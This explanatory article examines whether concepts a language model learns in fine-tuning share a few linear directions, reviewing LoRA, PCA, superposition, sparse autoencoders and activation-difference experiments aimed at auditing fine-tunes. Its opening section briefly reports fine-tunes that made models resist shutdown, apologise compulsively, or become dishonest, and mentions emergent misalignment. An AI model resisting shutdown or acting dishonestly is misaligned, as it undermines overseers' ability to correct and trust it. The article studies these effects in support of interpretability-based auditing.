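# Whether the concepts a language model learns in fine-tuning form a low-dimensional linear subspace

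## What fine-tuning changes inside a language model

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model, called the base model, usually on a small, specialised set of examples. Developers use it to give a model a tone, a skill, a body of facts or a rule to follow. A learned concept is a trait, behaviour, fact or rule that the fine-tuned model shows more than the base model did. Researchers disagree about how the network represents learned concepts. Some think they are all mixtures of a few shared directions in the space of the model's internal numbers, so researchers could find those directions once and look for them in every later fine-tune. Others think each concept takes up many directions of its own, so no short list of directions covers them all.

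In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) on about 150 everyday questions and answers that had nothing to do with distress. Afterwards, the model responded to criticism with repeated apologies. The dataset is one of 6,575 in a collection, each of which makes one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, more frequent. Most of the datasets (72%) also had their effect on all five other models that the team tried, so the cause is rarely specific to one small network. However, many of the effects are modest, and some vanished when the team repeated the training.

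People are bad at predicting such effects. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read samples from 64 of the datasets and picked the behaviour they expected from a list of eight. In 63% of trials they picked a behaviour that the dataset did produce, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Reading the data more carefully may not help much, since Shetty, Aden-Ali and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* that what a model learns from a dataset may not be visible in the individual examples.

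Commercial models have the same problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that training in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents had contributed to dishonesty in the previous model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic dropped that training, and Opus 4.8 was easier to scam in a simulated vending business. In the best-known cases, called emergent misalignment, training on narrow harmful data makes a model harmful in general. If such effects are this hard to predict from the data, the other place to look is the network, to find what the training changed and where.

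### Layers, activations and weights

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and sends that vector through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the process as a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. A layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix. It then computes something from the result, partly by bringing in information from other tokens, and adds its output back:

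stream after the layer = stream before the layer + output of the layer

At any point in the model, the residual stream is the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Each addition stays unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

An activation is the vector that a model computes at a given layer and token. The length of this vector is the model's width. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) examines Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 48 layers and a width of 5,120. A text of 100 tokens therefore gives 4,800 activations in this model, each made up of 5,120 numbers.

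Weights are the entries of the matrices. They stay the same whatever the input, while the model computes its activations afresh each time. Training alters only the weights, and the altered weights then produce different activations. A learned concept can thus leave its mark in two places. One is the weight update, the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's, which is a single fixed object. The other is the activation difference, which Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, write as

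h_adapted(x) − h_base(x)

where h is the activation at some layer and x is an input that both models receive. This difference can change from one input to the next. An investigator who had only ever given the apologising model polite questions might have measured the wrong thing.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning leaves every weight free to move. A single square matrix of width 4,096 holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights, and a model has hundreds of matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product serves as the weight update:

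W + BA

At rank 8, B is a 4,096 × 8 matrix and A is an 8 × 4,096 matrix. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the full matrix. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly like the base model until the first step.

The adapter's matrix A reduces an input vector x to eight numbers. Its matrix B then multiplies each of its eight columns by one of those numbers and adds the results. The adapter has "rank 8", meaning that whatever the input, it can add only a weighted sum of the same eight vectors to the output of the matrix it modifies.

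Hu and colleagues chose low-rank adapters because they suspected that the weight change in fine-tuning needs few dimensions, and on GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two could be enough where the full rank was 12,288. But the designer chooses the adapter's rank, so finding eight dimensions in a rank-8 adapter is little evidence of how many the concept needed, and no evidence about whether another fine-tune would use the same eight. The adapter's rank also doesn't limit how many dimensions the activation difference spans in later layers, because those layers transform what the adapter adds and can spread it over more directions.

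An adapter usually covers many matrices at once. Gröger and colleagues put rank-8 adapters on every linear projection of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, adding 9.2 million trainable parameters, about 0.6% of the model's size. Full fine-tuning has no such limit, so results from adapters may not carry over to it. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) addresses this by training Qwen2.5-32B with both methods on the same narrow datasets.

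### Directions, subspaces and PCA

Three dimensions are enough to show the geometry. Imagine a model of width three and four fine-tunes of it, P, Q, R and S. At one layer, averaged over many inputs, they have these activation differences:

| Fine-tune | Activation difference | Multiple of (1, 1, 0) | Multiple of (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (3, 3, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Q | (−3, −3, 1) | −3 | 1 |
| R | (1, 1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
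| S | (−1, −1, −1) | −1 | −1 |

A direction is a vector without its length, so (3, 3, 1) and (6, 6, 2) have the same direction. A subspace contains every vector that can be made by scaling and adding a given set of directions. Here, all four differences can be made from (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so they lie in a plane, which is a two-dimensional subspace. These two directions are a basis for the plane, and (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) are another. Data of this kind can establish the subspace without showing which basis, if any, is the meaningful one.

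None of the twelve numbers in the differences is zero, so checking the coordinates one at a time would reveal no pattern. There is no reason to expect individual coordinates to be more informative in a real model. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions, because the individual coordinates have no special status.

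Projection finds the part of a vector that lies in a subspace. Suppose a fifth fine-tune, T, has the difference (4, 2, 1). To project it onto the plane, we take its dot product with each basis vector (multiplying matching entries and adding) and divide by that basis vector's squared length. This gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 for (1, 1, 0) and 1/1 = 1 for (0, 0, 1). We can handle the two basis vectors separately because they are at right angles. The projection is 3 × (1, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 3, 1), and the remainder is (1, −1, 0). The projection has a squared length of 19 and the remainder 2, so about 90% of T's squared length of 21 lies in the plane. A fine-tune with the difference (2, −2, 0) would have a projection of zero, so a search confined to the plane would miss it completely.

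Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions from the vectors. It subtracts the vectors' average, which is zero in this example, and finds the direction with the largest sum of squared projections. Then it finds the next best direction at right angles to the first, and so on. For P, Q, R and S, the best direction is (1, 1, 0), where the squared projections are 18, 18, 2 and 2, which add up to 40. The sum is 4 along (0, 0, 1) and 0 along (1, −1, 0). The first component therefore explains 40/44 of the variance, or 91%, the second explains 9%, and the third explains none.

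In real measurements, the variance in the remaining directions never drops to exactly zero, so researchers have to choose how much variance the subspace must explain. A small sample can also mislead. After PCA subtracts their average, four vectors span at most three dimensions, so vectors from four unrelated fine-tunes of a model with width 5,120 would fit into three dimensions just as well as vectors from four related ones.

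### Concepts as directions

All this geometry is of use only if directions mean something. The linear representation hypothesis holds that they do: concepts correspond to directions in activation space, the presence of several concepts adds their directions together, and the strength of a concept scales its direction up or down. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) puts it in terms of features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents. If features 1, 2 and so on have the directions W₁, W₂, … and the strengths x₁, x₂, …, the activation is

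x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

If (1, 1, 0) stands for an informal style and (0, 0, 1) for Monday, a very informal text that vaguely alludes to Monday might be represented by 3 × (1, 1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 3, 0.5).

Chris Olah later distinguished adding and scaling from the idea that each feature has only one dimension (Anthropic, *Circuits Updates*, 2024). He thought the former mattered much more, because a concept that fills a small subspace would require little change to existing methods, whereas a failure of adding and scaling would send researchers "back to the drawing board". *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) presents counterexamples to both properties. Even if the hypothesis is true, it does not limit the number of directions, so a thousand learned concepts could have a thousand independent directions.

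A model's width does not determine how many features it can represent, because of superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with red, green and blue as directions 120 degrees apart in two dimensions. Red is read by projecting onto the red direction, so when only green is present, the reading is −0.5 where it should be 0. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call such errors interference. A network can remove this one by setting negative readings to zero, but when red and green appear together at full strength, red reads 0.5 where it should be 1. The arrangement therefore suits features that seldom occur together. Interference is usually smaller in high dimensions: at width 5,120, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.014, on a scale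 where 1 means identical. The 2022 demonstration of superposition used small artificial networks, and its claims about how far the result extends to real ones were cautious.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained on the activations of the first, that is meant to undo superposition. It learns a dictionary of directions, often many times more than the activations have dimensions, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. As *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) explains, a common form of training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total strength of the directions used, which pushes most strengths to zero. A low error does not prove that the dictionary is right. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Three designs reproduced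 about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one of these matched 3 of the 3,200. The fourth recovered 99.9% in that test, but only 43% in a less uniform one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats reconstruction, recovery of known features and preservation of behaviour as separate tests.

### What a short list would allow

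Anthropic had trained an SAE dictionary with 13 million features by 2024, and Olah guessed that at least a hundred times as many remained to be found. No auditor could check that many by hand for every new fine-tune. If learned concepts draw on only a few dozen shared directions, an auditor could check those instead. The auditor would run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same prompts, take the activation differences, and project them onto the shared directions. Fifty directions would give fifty numbers per layer, plus a remainder measuring how much of the change they don't capture. For the apologising model, a large value on a distress direction could have alerted the auditor before anyone thought to test how the model responds to criticism.

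Without such a list, the auditor has to guess which behaviours to test for, and the researchers in the study by Ye and colleagues guessed only a little better than chance. A list compiled from past fine-tunes would help somewhat, but it might miss a concept unlike any of those already on it. A more ambitious aim is therefore to find the directions in the base model, before fine-tuning.

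## Two accounts of a learned concept and what each predicts

An auditor who hopes to find a short list of directions in the base model relies on three claims. The one-direction claim is that the fine-tuned model represents a given learned concept with one direction or very few. The shared-subspace claim is that the directions of many learned concepts together span far fewer dimensions than there are concepts. The recoverability claim is that researchers can find this subspace from the base model alone.

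### Why none of the claims implies the next

Suppose researchers fine-tune a model in a hundred ways and find one direction for each learned concept. Adding the direction to the base model's activations produces the behaviour, and removing it from the fine-tuned model's activations stops it. The one-direction claim is true of all hundred concepts. But if the directions are unrelated, they span a hundred dimensions, and knowing them doesn't help researchers find the direction for another concept.

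Now suppose that all hundred concepts are mixtures of the same five directions. The shared-subspace claim is then true, but the recoverability claim may still be false. The five directions might exist in the base model among millions of others, indistinguishable from the rest until fine-tuning strengthens them. Or fine-tuning might create them, for instance because every dataset used the same style of answer. Either way, researchers would have to identify the directions from past fine-tunes, and might have to do so again for each new base model.

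If a five-dimensional subspace contains every learned concept, no concept needs more than five directions. A concept shown to need hundreds of directions would therefore refute the claim that all learned concepts share a small subspace, but finding one that needs only a single direction would neither confirm nor refute it.

A million concepts in a model of width 4,096 span at most 4,096 dimensions, so any sufficiently large collection of concepts satisfies the shared-subspace claim as worded. The claim is informative only when the subspace's dimension is small compared with both the number of concepts and the model's width.

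On the shared-basis view, the one-direction and shared-subspace claims are true, and in the view's ambitious form so is the recoverability claim. On the distributed-encoding view, all three are false. An intermediate position, which has no common name, is that every learned concept has its own direction but the directions are unrelated. Much of the evidence for compact concepts fits this position as well as it fits a shared basis, including the finding by Gröger and colleagues that one constant vector per layer can replace a whole LoRA adapter.

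### The case for a shared basis

The oldest evidence is that fine-tuning can succeed with very few adjustable numbers. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, froze a model's weights θ₀ and trained only a short vector v, which a fixed random matrix P spread over all the weights:

θ = θ₀ + Pv

They then looked for the fewest numbers v could contain and still reach 90% of the full fine-tuning score. This count is the task's intrinsic dimension. RoBERTa-Large, with about 355 million parameters, needed 207 numbers to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, including a few that set the strength of the change in each layer. It needed 774 to recognise duplicate questions, although that dataset was about a hundred times larger. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 for the first task and 8,030 for the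 second.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained a RoBERTa model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks at regular intervals. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily during pre-training, even though the pre-training did not include the tasks. They inferred that pre-training teaches a model to compress such tasks, so fine-tuning has less to specify as the model learns more.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) took this much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers instead of giving it answers to copy. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained numbers and to 95% with 120. Training on written solutions instead gave 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.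 They argue that a score carries little information, all of it about the task, while a written solution also makes the model store wording and other irrelevant detail. The apologising model learned from written answers, so 13 is a poor guide to how many trained numbers it needed.

Another argument is that a short fine-tune tends to reuse representations the base model already has, because training changes the weights in whatever way reduces the error fastest. If the base model already has a direction for distressed speech, a small change to the weights that feed it can make the model apologetic within a few hundred examples. Building a new representation would take coordinated changes in many matrices, and training may stop long before that. If the base model has a limited number of general directions for tone, persona or confidence, many fine-tunes will use the same ones.

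To test concepts that a model could not simply reuse, Gröger and colleagues taught 18 models two arbitrary rules, a letter cipher and a lookup table, along with several traits, such as answering in a given language or persona. They then replaced what each adapter adds with its average, so that every input received the same shift. The models kept 88% of the gain on the traits and 74% on the arbitrary rules. Reuse would predict a gap in this direction, but the gap isn't large. Reuse also doesn't imply a short list of candidates for an auditor to check, since each fine-tune could reuse any one of 13 million existing features.

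The third consideration is that small changes are roughly linear. If δ is a small weight update and J is the matrix of derivatives of an activation h with respect to the weights, then

h(θ₀ + δ) − h(θ₀) ≈ Jδ

The effects of two small updates therefore add, and doubling an update doubles its effect, as mixing concepts from a basis requires. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, found such a link between weights and activations in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They took a single training step on a true-or-false task and measured how it shifted the activations. The shift had a cosine similarity of 0.58 with a steering vector computed separately from true and false statements. Two random directions in that model would typically overlap by about 0.03.

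Linearity alone doesn't limit the number of dimensions, because J can map different updates to thousands of different directions. The linear approximation also changes as training moves the weights. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko trained a small transformer on several tasks, overtrained it on one until it lost another, and then retrained it briefly on the mixture. They looked for a subspace containing the weight change that restored the lost task. The subspace of the lost task's gradients contained a modest fraction of this change when measured just before the retraining, and almost none when measured before the forgetting. With LoRA adapters on GPT-2 models, a basis built from the first few steps of retraining captured 77% of the change, though those steps are part of that change. This is a problem for the recoverability claim, because the low-dimensional structure was real but became visible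 only once retraining had begun. The evidence comes mostly from small models, and they could only partly confirm the low-rank structure in models with billions of parameters.

### The case for distributed encoding

A model has plenty of room to give every concept its own directions, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, as a lemma in *Hyper-ES* (2026) states. In 4,096 dimensions, 100,000 random directions form about five billion pairs, and on average fewer than one pair overlaps by more than 0.1. A model could still leave most of this room unused.

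Training also does little to keep a concept compact, because the loss measures how well the model produces the target answers and ordinarily includes no penalty for using more directions. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) shows how far apart two solutions to the same task can be. It compares Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained with GRPO, a standard form of gradient-based reinforcement learning, and with evolution strategies, which tests randomly perturbed copies of the model and moves the weights towards the copies that score well. On an arithmetic puzzle, both methods raised accuracy from 20.5% to about 75%, but the evolution-strategies update was 87 times as long as the GRPO update and nearly perpendicular to it. The stable rank, a measure of how many dimensions a matrix effectively uses, averaged about 1,100 for evolution strategies and 60 for GRPO.

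Hoy and colleagues attribute the difference to a random walk. Moving the weights in most directions hardly changes the score, so the noise that evolution strategies adds in those directions accumulates. The squared length of the update grows with the number of parameters and the number of steps, and shrinks as the update is averaged over more perturbed copies. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) reports a matching pattern for a language model learning Sudoku. Beyond a certain number of copies, adding more kept making the updates smaller, but the improvement in reward stayed the same.

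Gradient training can also spread an update across many directions. When Gröger and colleagues removed the rank limit from their adapters, the updates reached a median stable rank of 47, although they changed the model's behaviour about as much as rank-8 adapters did.

These results concern weight updates, which can contain a compact concept along with many unrelated changes. Hoy and colleagues found that moving a short way along the GRPO update was enough to reach its full accuracy, so the part that mattered may have been small in both methods. A high-rank weight update is therefore weak evidence that the concept itself spans many directions.

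### What random subspaces and neural thickets can establish

Aghajanyan and colleagues chose at random the 200 dimensions that were enough to fine-tune RoBERTa-Large, which makes intrinsic dimension look like weaker evidence for a shared basis. Another random draw would have given an almost perpendicular subspace, and there is no reason to think it would have worked less well.

Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, explain why such a search can succeed. In three-dimensional space, suppose that the good solutions form a plane. Almost any line through the starting point will cross that plane somewhere, so a searcher who can adjust only one number will still find a solution. The line needs no special property, because the set of solutions is so large. More generally, two random subspaces of dimensions d and d₂ in a D-dimensional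 space meet with high probability once d + d₂ exceeds D. For a set of solutions of any shape, Larsen and colleagues replace d₂ with w², where w measures how wide the set looks from the starting point. A random subspace should then succeed once

d > D − w²

They trained small image classifiers in random subspaces and found the predicted sharp transition from almost no successes to almost all. They also found that fewer dimensions were enough when training started nearer to a good solution. This could also explain why intrinsic dimension falls during pre-training, without assuming a shared basis. On this reading, RoBERTa's intrinsic dimension of 207 is roughly the number of independent conditions that the task places on the weights, not the number of directions that represent the task.

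The method of Morris and colleagues is a partial exception, because it confines the change to the dominant directions of the base model's weight matrices and then mixes those directions at random. This makes their result somewhat more favourable to a basis that comes from the base model. But they don't argue for any particular choice of directions, and their result doesn't establish that the dominant directions are better than others.

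In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) used no training steps. They added different random noise to the weights of many copies of a model and tested each copy on a task. Among Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the fraction of perturbations that improved the score by a given margin rose with model size. Gan and Isola call the surroundings of a large pre-trained model a thicket because they are dense with models that are better at some task. They typically drew several thousand perturbations, kept the best 50 models, and combined their answers by vote. This method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with the same training computation, though each answer took 50 times as much computation to produce. It failed on a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters and on models without pre-training.

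Noise that helped a perturbed model with one task often hurt it on another. Gan and Isola ranked 500 perturbations on each of seven tasks, and the rankings differed more between tasks in larger models. Independent directions for each task would produce this pattern, although seven tasks are too few for counting dimensions. Some of the gain was superficial. On school mathematics problems, 19.0 percentage points of the perturbed models' accuracy came from fixing the format of answers that the base model had already got right, and 12.3 came from problems it had got wrong. A direction for answer format could appear in many fine-tunes even if it were unrelated to what each was meant to teach.

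Thickets may seem to favour distributed encoding, since useful changes turn up wherever one looks. However, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko proved that random search can work even if only one direction matters. Let a be the direction in weight space that improves a task, and let δ be random noise with standard deviation σ in every weight. As long as the score changes linearly, the improvement is the dot product of a and δ. Its standard deviation is σ‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the length of a, and this does not depend on the number of weights. The best of N draws improves the score by about

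σ‖a‖√(2 log N)

when N is large. For 1,000 draws, the best one lies about 3.2 standard deviations along a, whether the model has ten million weights or ten billion. In a model with a billion weights, only about one ten-thousandth of that draw's length points along a, and the rest is noise that happens to do little harm.

Gan and Isola themselves suggest that a thicket could arise from a few task-relevant directions inside a broad region of good weights. Both views therefore predict success in a random subspace. Such success removes a popular argument for the shared basis without supporting distributed encoding.

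### Concepts that are not single directions

Some concepts occupy only a few dimensions but need more than one. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, in calendar order. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into simpler parts that are either statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of a place might be, or never occur together, as with breeds of dog. The circle can't be split in either way, because a point's horizontal position constrains its vertical position and both matter for most days. They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and found evidence that the models use them to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

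Circular features complicate the shared-basis view only slightly, because it allows a concept to have a few directions. They do add to the number of dimensions, since a hundred unrelated circles fill 200. They also show that one can find the right subspace without understanding it. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved a weekday's activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's output barely changed near each of the seven days and changed quickly between them. Engels and colleagues had taken positions between the days to represent times of day. In the newer experiments, changing the time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing an activation along the circle also had almost no effect on the hour that the model predicted. The weekdays do lie on a circle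 in the plane, but most points on that circle seem to represent nothing. An auditor who projected a fine-tuned model's activation into this plane and found it halfway between two days could not readily interpret it.

Magnitude coding is a more serious departure. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, to repeat a sequence of up to nine symbols. The smallest networks stored the symbols at different scales in the same space, much as 7 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.3 stores two digits in one number. Anyone who knows the scheme can recover both digits, although neither has its own direction.

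Csordás and colleagues tested this by trying to swap one stored symbol for another. In networks of width 48, swaps that assumed a separate subspace for each position never worked, while swaps based on magnitude worked 83% of the time. In networks of width 1,024, swaps that assumed separate subspaces worked every time. If a fine-tuned model used magnitude coding, its concepts could lie in a very small subspace and still be unreadable by projection. But the networks that relied on magnitude had few dimensions for separate subspaces, and large transformers are much wider.

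A model may also have concepts that no vector represents. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) separated two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version, which Smith considered well supported, is that networks represent some concepts as directions. The strong version is that they represent all concepts this way. If each of those directions also had a single meaning that people can understand, a long enough catalogue of directions would describe the whole model. Smith doubted this, and later wrote that the essay should have been more confident that the strong hypothesis is wrong.

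Smith's main argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program can move its knights correctly without explicitly representing how knights move, because a collection of circuits and rules of thumb can together produce the right moves. Some knowledge must be tacit in this way. If applying a rule always required consulting an explicit representation of it, the program would need another rule for reading that representation, then another for reading that rule, and so on without end. Similarly, a fine-tuned model might resist shutdown because of many small changes in how it responds to different situations, with no direction that represents resistance. Its activations would still differ from the base model's, but the differences would be by-products of the behaviour, and removing any one of them might have little effect.

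The shared-basis view requires only that the model represent what fine-tuning adds as directions, so it doesn't depend on the strong hypothesis. What fine-tuning adds may be a small and unusually simple part of what the model does.

### A toy spectrum

To see what PCA would find in each case, suppose researchers fine-tune a model of width 4,096 to learn 100 concepts. They average each concept's activation differences over many inputs, then run PCA on the resulting 100 vectors.

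If every vector is a random mixture of the same five directions, the first five principal components explain all the variance, very roughly 20% each. If the 100 vectors instead point in independent random directions, explaining all the variance takes 99 components, because subtracting the average removes one dimension. Each explains about 1%. The shares range from about 0.7% to 1.3% because the vectors overlap slightly by chance, so the top five together explain about 6%.

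The two accounts differ more sharply in what they predict for a new concept. If concepts share a basis, the five components found from the first 100 concepts contain all of the 101st. If their directions are independent, five components contain on average 5/4,096 of its squared length, or about 0.1%. Even all 99 components, which explain 100% of the variance among the first 100 concepts, contain only about 2.4%. Testing whether the components capture new concepts therefore requires concepts that were not used to find them, however much variance the components explain among the original ones.

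Real data may well fall between the two accounts. If half of each vector's squared length comes from five shared directions and half from a direction of its own, the top five components explain a little over half of the variance, and the remaining 94 explain about 0.5% each. The shared subspace exists in this case, but an auditor who relied on it would miss half of every new concept, including whatever makes that concept different from the others.

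This analysis cannot distinguish the distributed-encoding view from the middle position, in which each concept has its own single direction. The average activation difference is one vector however the model encodes the concept, and unrelated averages give a flat spectrum under both views. To tell them apart, researchers need to examine how a single concept's activation differences vary from input to input and what happens when they add or remove directions. These interventions rely on adding and scaling working as expected, which Hewitt's counterexamples call into question. The table gives the idealised predictions for the toy model, with five shared directions.

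| Test | Shared basis | One direction each, nothing in common | Distributed encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum of one concept's activation differences over many inputs | At most five components matter | One component dominates | Variance falls off slowly over many components |
| Spectrum of 100 concepts' average differences | Top five components explain nearly everything | About 1% per component, 6% for the top five | About 1% per component, 6% for the top five |
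| Share of a held-out concept in the top five components | Nearly all | About 0.1% | About 0.1% |
| Adding directions to the base model's activations | Some mixture of the five produces a held-out concept | Only the concept's own direction produces it | No small set of directions produces it fully |
| Removing directions from the fine-tuned model's activations | Removing the five stops every learned concept | Removing one direction stops one concept and spares the rest | Removing a few directions leaves most of the behaviour |

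## How to measure the change in one fine-tuned model

The one-direction claim is the easiest of the three to test, because it requires only a base model, one fine-tuned version and a set of inputs. Measuring the differences between the two models' activations shows whether fine-tuning shifts the activations in the same direction for all inputs. An intervention then shows whether the learned concept depends on that shared shift. On ordinary question-answering tasks, the two results partly conflict.

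### Splitting the activation difference

The experimenter runs both models on the same inputs, none of them from the training data, and takes the activation difference at a chosen layer and token. This gives one vector per input, F(x). The average of these vectors, F̄, is the part that all inputs share, and F(x) − F̄ is the input-specific rest. Gröger and colleagues compare the two parts by their energy, meaning the average squared length. The energies add up:

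average of ‖F(x)‖² = ‖F̄‖² + average of ‖F(x) − F̄‖²

The cross terms vanish because the input-specific parts average to zero. Dividing ‖F̄‖² by the left-hand side gives the mean's share of the energy. For example, if two inputs have the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), their mean is (3, 0). The mean has a squared length of 9 and each difference has a squared length of 10, so the mean's share is 90%.

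Gröger and colleagues applied this to 18 open models with up to about 27 billion parameters, and trained each on 26 benchmarks. Seventeen are tasks with labelled answers, such as classifying news articles or answering medical exam questions. The other nine are behaviours: four traits (answering in French, as a pirate, as a grumpy critic or in bullet points), three transformations such as repeating the input, and the letter cipher and lookup table. With rank-8 LoRA adapters, the mean accounted for 83% of the energy on the tasks and 71% on the behaviours. With full fine-tuning, it accounted for 81% on the tasks, so the pattern doesn't come from the adapter's design.

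Untrained adapters come close to these figures, so the figures are weaker evidence for a single direction than they appear. In trained adapters, the cosine similarity between an input's difference and the mean difference averaged 0.91 on the tasks, compared with 0.84 in adapters with random weights. The gap was wider on the behaviours, at 0.84 compared with 0.66. A likely reason is that an adapter multiplies its update ΔW by the incoming activation z, and the activations at a given point in a model share a large average μ. In that case ΔWμ is larger than ΔW(z − μ) for almost any ΔW, including a random one. A high share is therefore partly a property of the base model, and it means little without the figure for a random adapter of the same rank.

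### Keeping the mean or removing it

An intervention asks what the behaviour depends on. Besides replacing what each adapter adds with its mean, Gröger and colleagues did the opposite: they subtracted the mean at every token and left the rest. They scored both by the fraction of the adapter's gain that survived:

fraction kept = (score after the intervention − base score) / (score with the full adapter − base score)

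They repeated the experiment on the behaviours with an unrestricted update, which trains the same matrices without LoRA's limit on rank.

| Benchmarks | LoRA, mean only | LoRA, mean removed | Unrestricted, mean only | Unrestricted, mean removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% | – | – |
| 4 traits | 88% | 33% | 69% | 26% |
| 3 transformations | 92% | 57% | 74% | 49% |
| Cipher and lookup table | 74% | 26% | 54% | 19% |

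On the tasks, the two fractions, 85% and 61%, add up to 146%. If the mean and the rest had supplied separate portions of the gain, the sum would be about 100%. Each part alone can therefore produce most of what the model learned, so the encoding is not unique. An auditor could correctly show that the mean direction produces the skill, but would be wrong to expect that removing that direction would remove the skill.

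Two other ways of removing the mean left even more of the gain. Subtracting one mean at the last token and a separate one at the earlier tokens left 84%, and projecting out the mean's direction left 75%. The original 61% may be too low, because subtracting the last token's mean at the earlier tokens may itself do damage.

These results don't establish that the encoding is distributed, because in a rank-8 adapter the rest spans at most eight dimensions at each matrix and so could itself be compact. The one-direction claim also fits the traits much better than the tasks. For French, when Gröger and colleagues checked the scores with a language-identification program, the mean alone kept 99% of the gain and removing it left 16%.

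The test can also come out clearly negative. OLMo-2-7B's developers released checkpoints from throughout its pre-training. At an early checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, a rank-8 adapter taught the model to answer in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin writing systems, but neither the adapter's mean alone nor the rest alone produced any of them. After 105 billion tokens, the mean alone produced 37 to 40. So not every LoRA adapter contains a constant push, and the high figures for finished models are informative.

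### High rank without many directions

The unrestricted updates had a median stable rank of 47, yet 95% of the energy of what they added to the activations was in the mean, slightly more than for LoRA. This is possible because a matrix that can produce outputs in many directions still produces nearly the same output every time if its input barely changes. The same update can therefore look distributed in the weights and like a single direction in the activations.

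Here too, the share of energy did not match the effect on behaviour. The unrestricted update had a higher share of its energy in its mean than LoRA did, but the mean alone preserved less of its gain on the traits, 69% against 87% for LoRA in the same runs. In two models, the mean alone preserved very little of the gain on traits and transformations together: 13% in Mistral-7B and 2% in SmolLM2-1.7B. Most published evidence for compact concepts comes from LoRA, so this gap is a reason to expect somewhat weaker results from unrestricted training. Gröger and colleagues could not run the same intervention on full fine-tuning, which changes every weight at once.

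### The shift adapter

If a constant vector is enough, one can train it directly. The shift adapter of Gröger and colleagues adds one learned vector to each layer's output, the same for every input and token. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the adapter has 28 vectors of 1,536 numbers, or 43,008 parameters in all, compared with 9.2 million for the rank-8 LoRA adapter.

Averaged over the 17 tasks and 18 models, the shift adapter scored 0.746, LoRA 0.745 and the base model 0.620. Raising LoRA's rank from 1 to 64 changed its score by only 0.003. The two methods learned to answer largely the same questions. When one method correctly answered a question that the base model had got wrong, the other method did too 82% of the time, compared with 51% expected by chance.

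Adding the same vector on every input can change the answers in different ways, because the later layers combine it with activations that differ from input to input. But the base model's own layers compute all of these different effects. Gröger and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly switches on abilities the base model already has.

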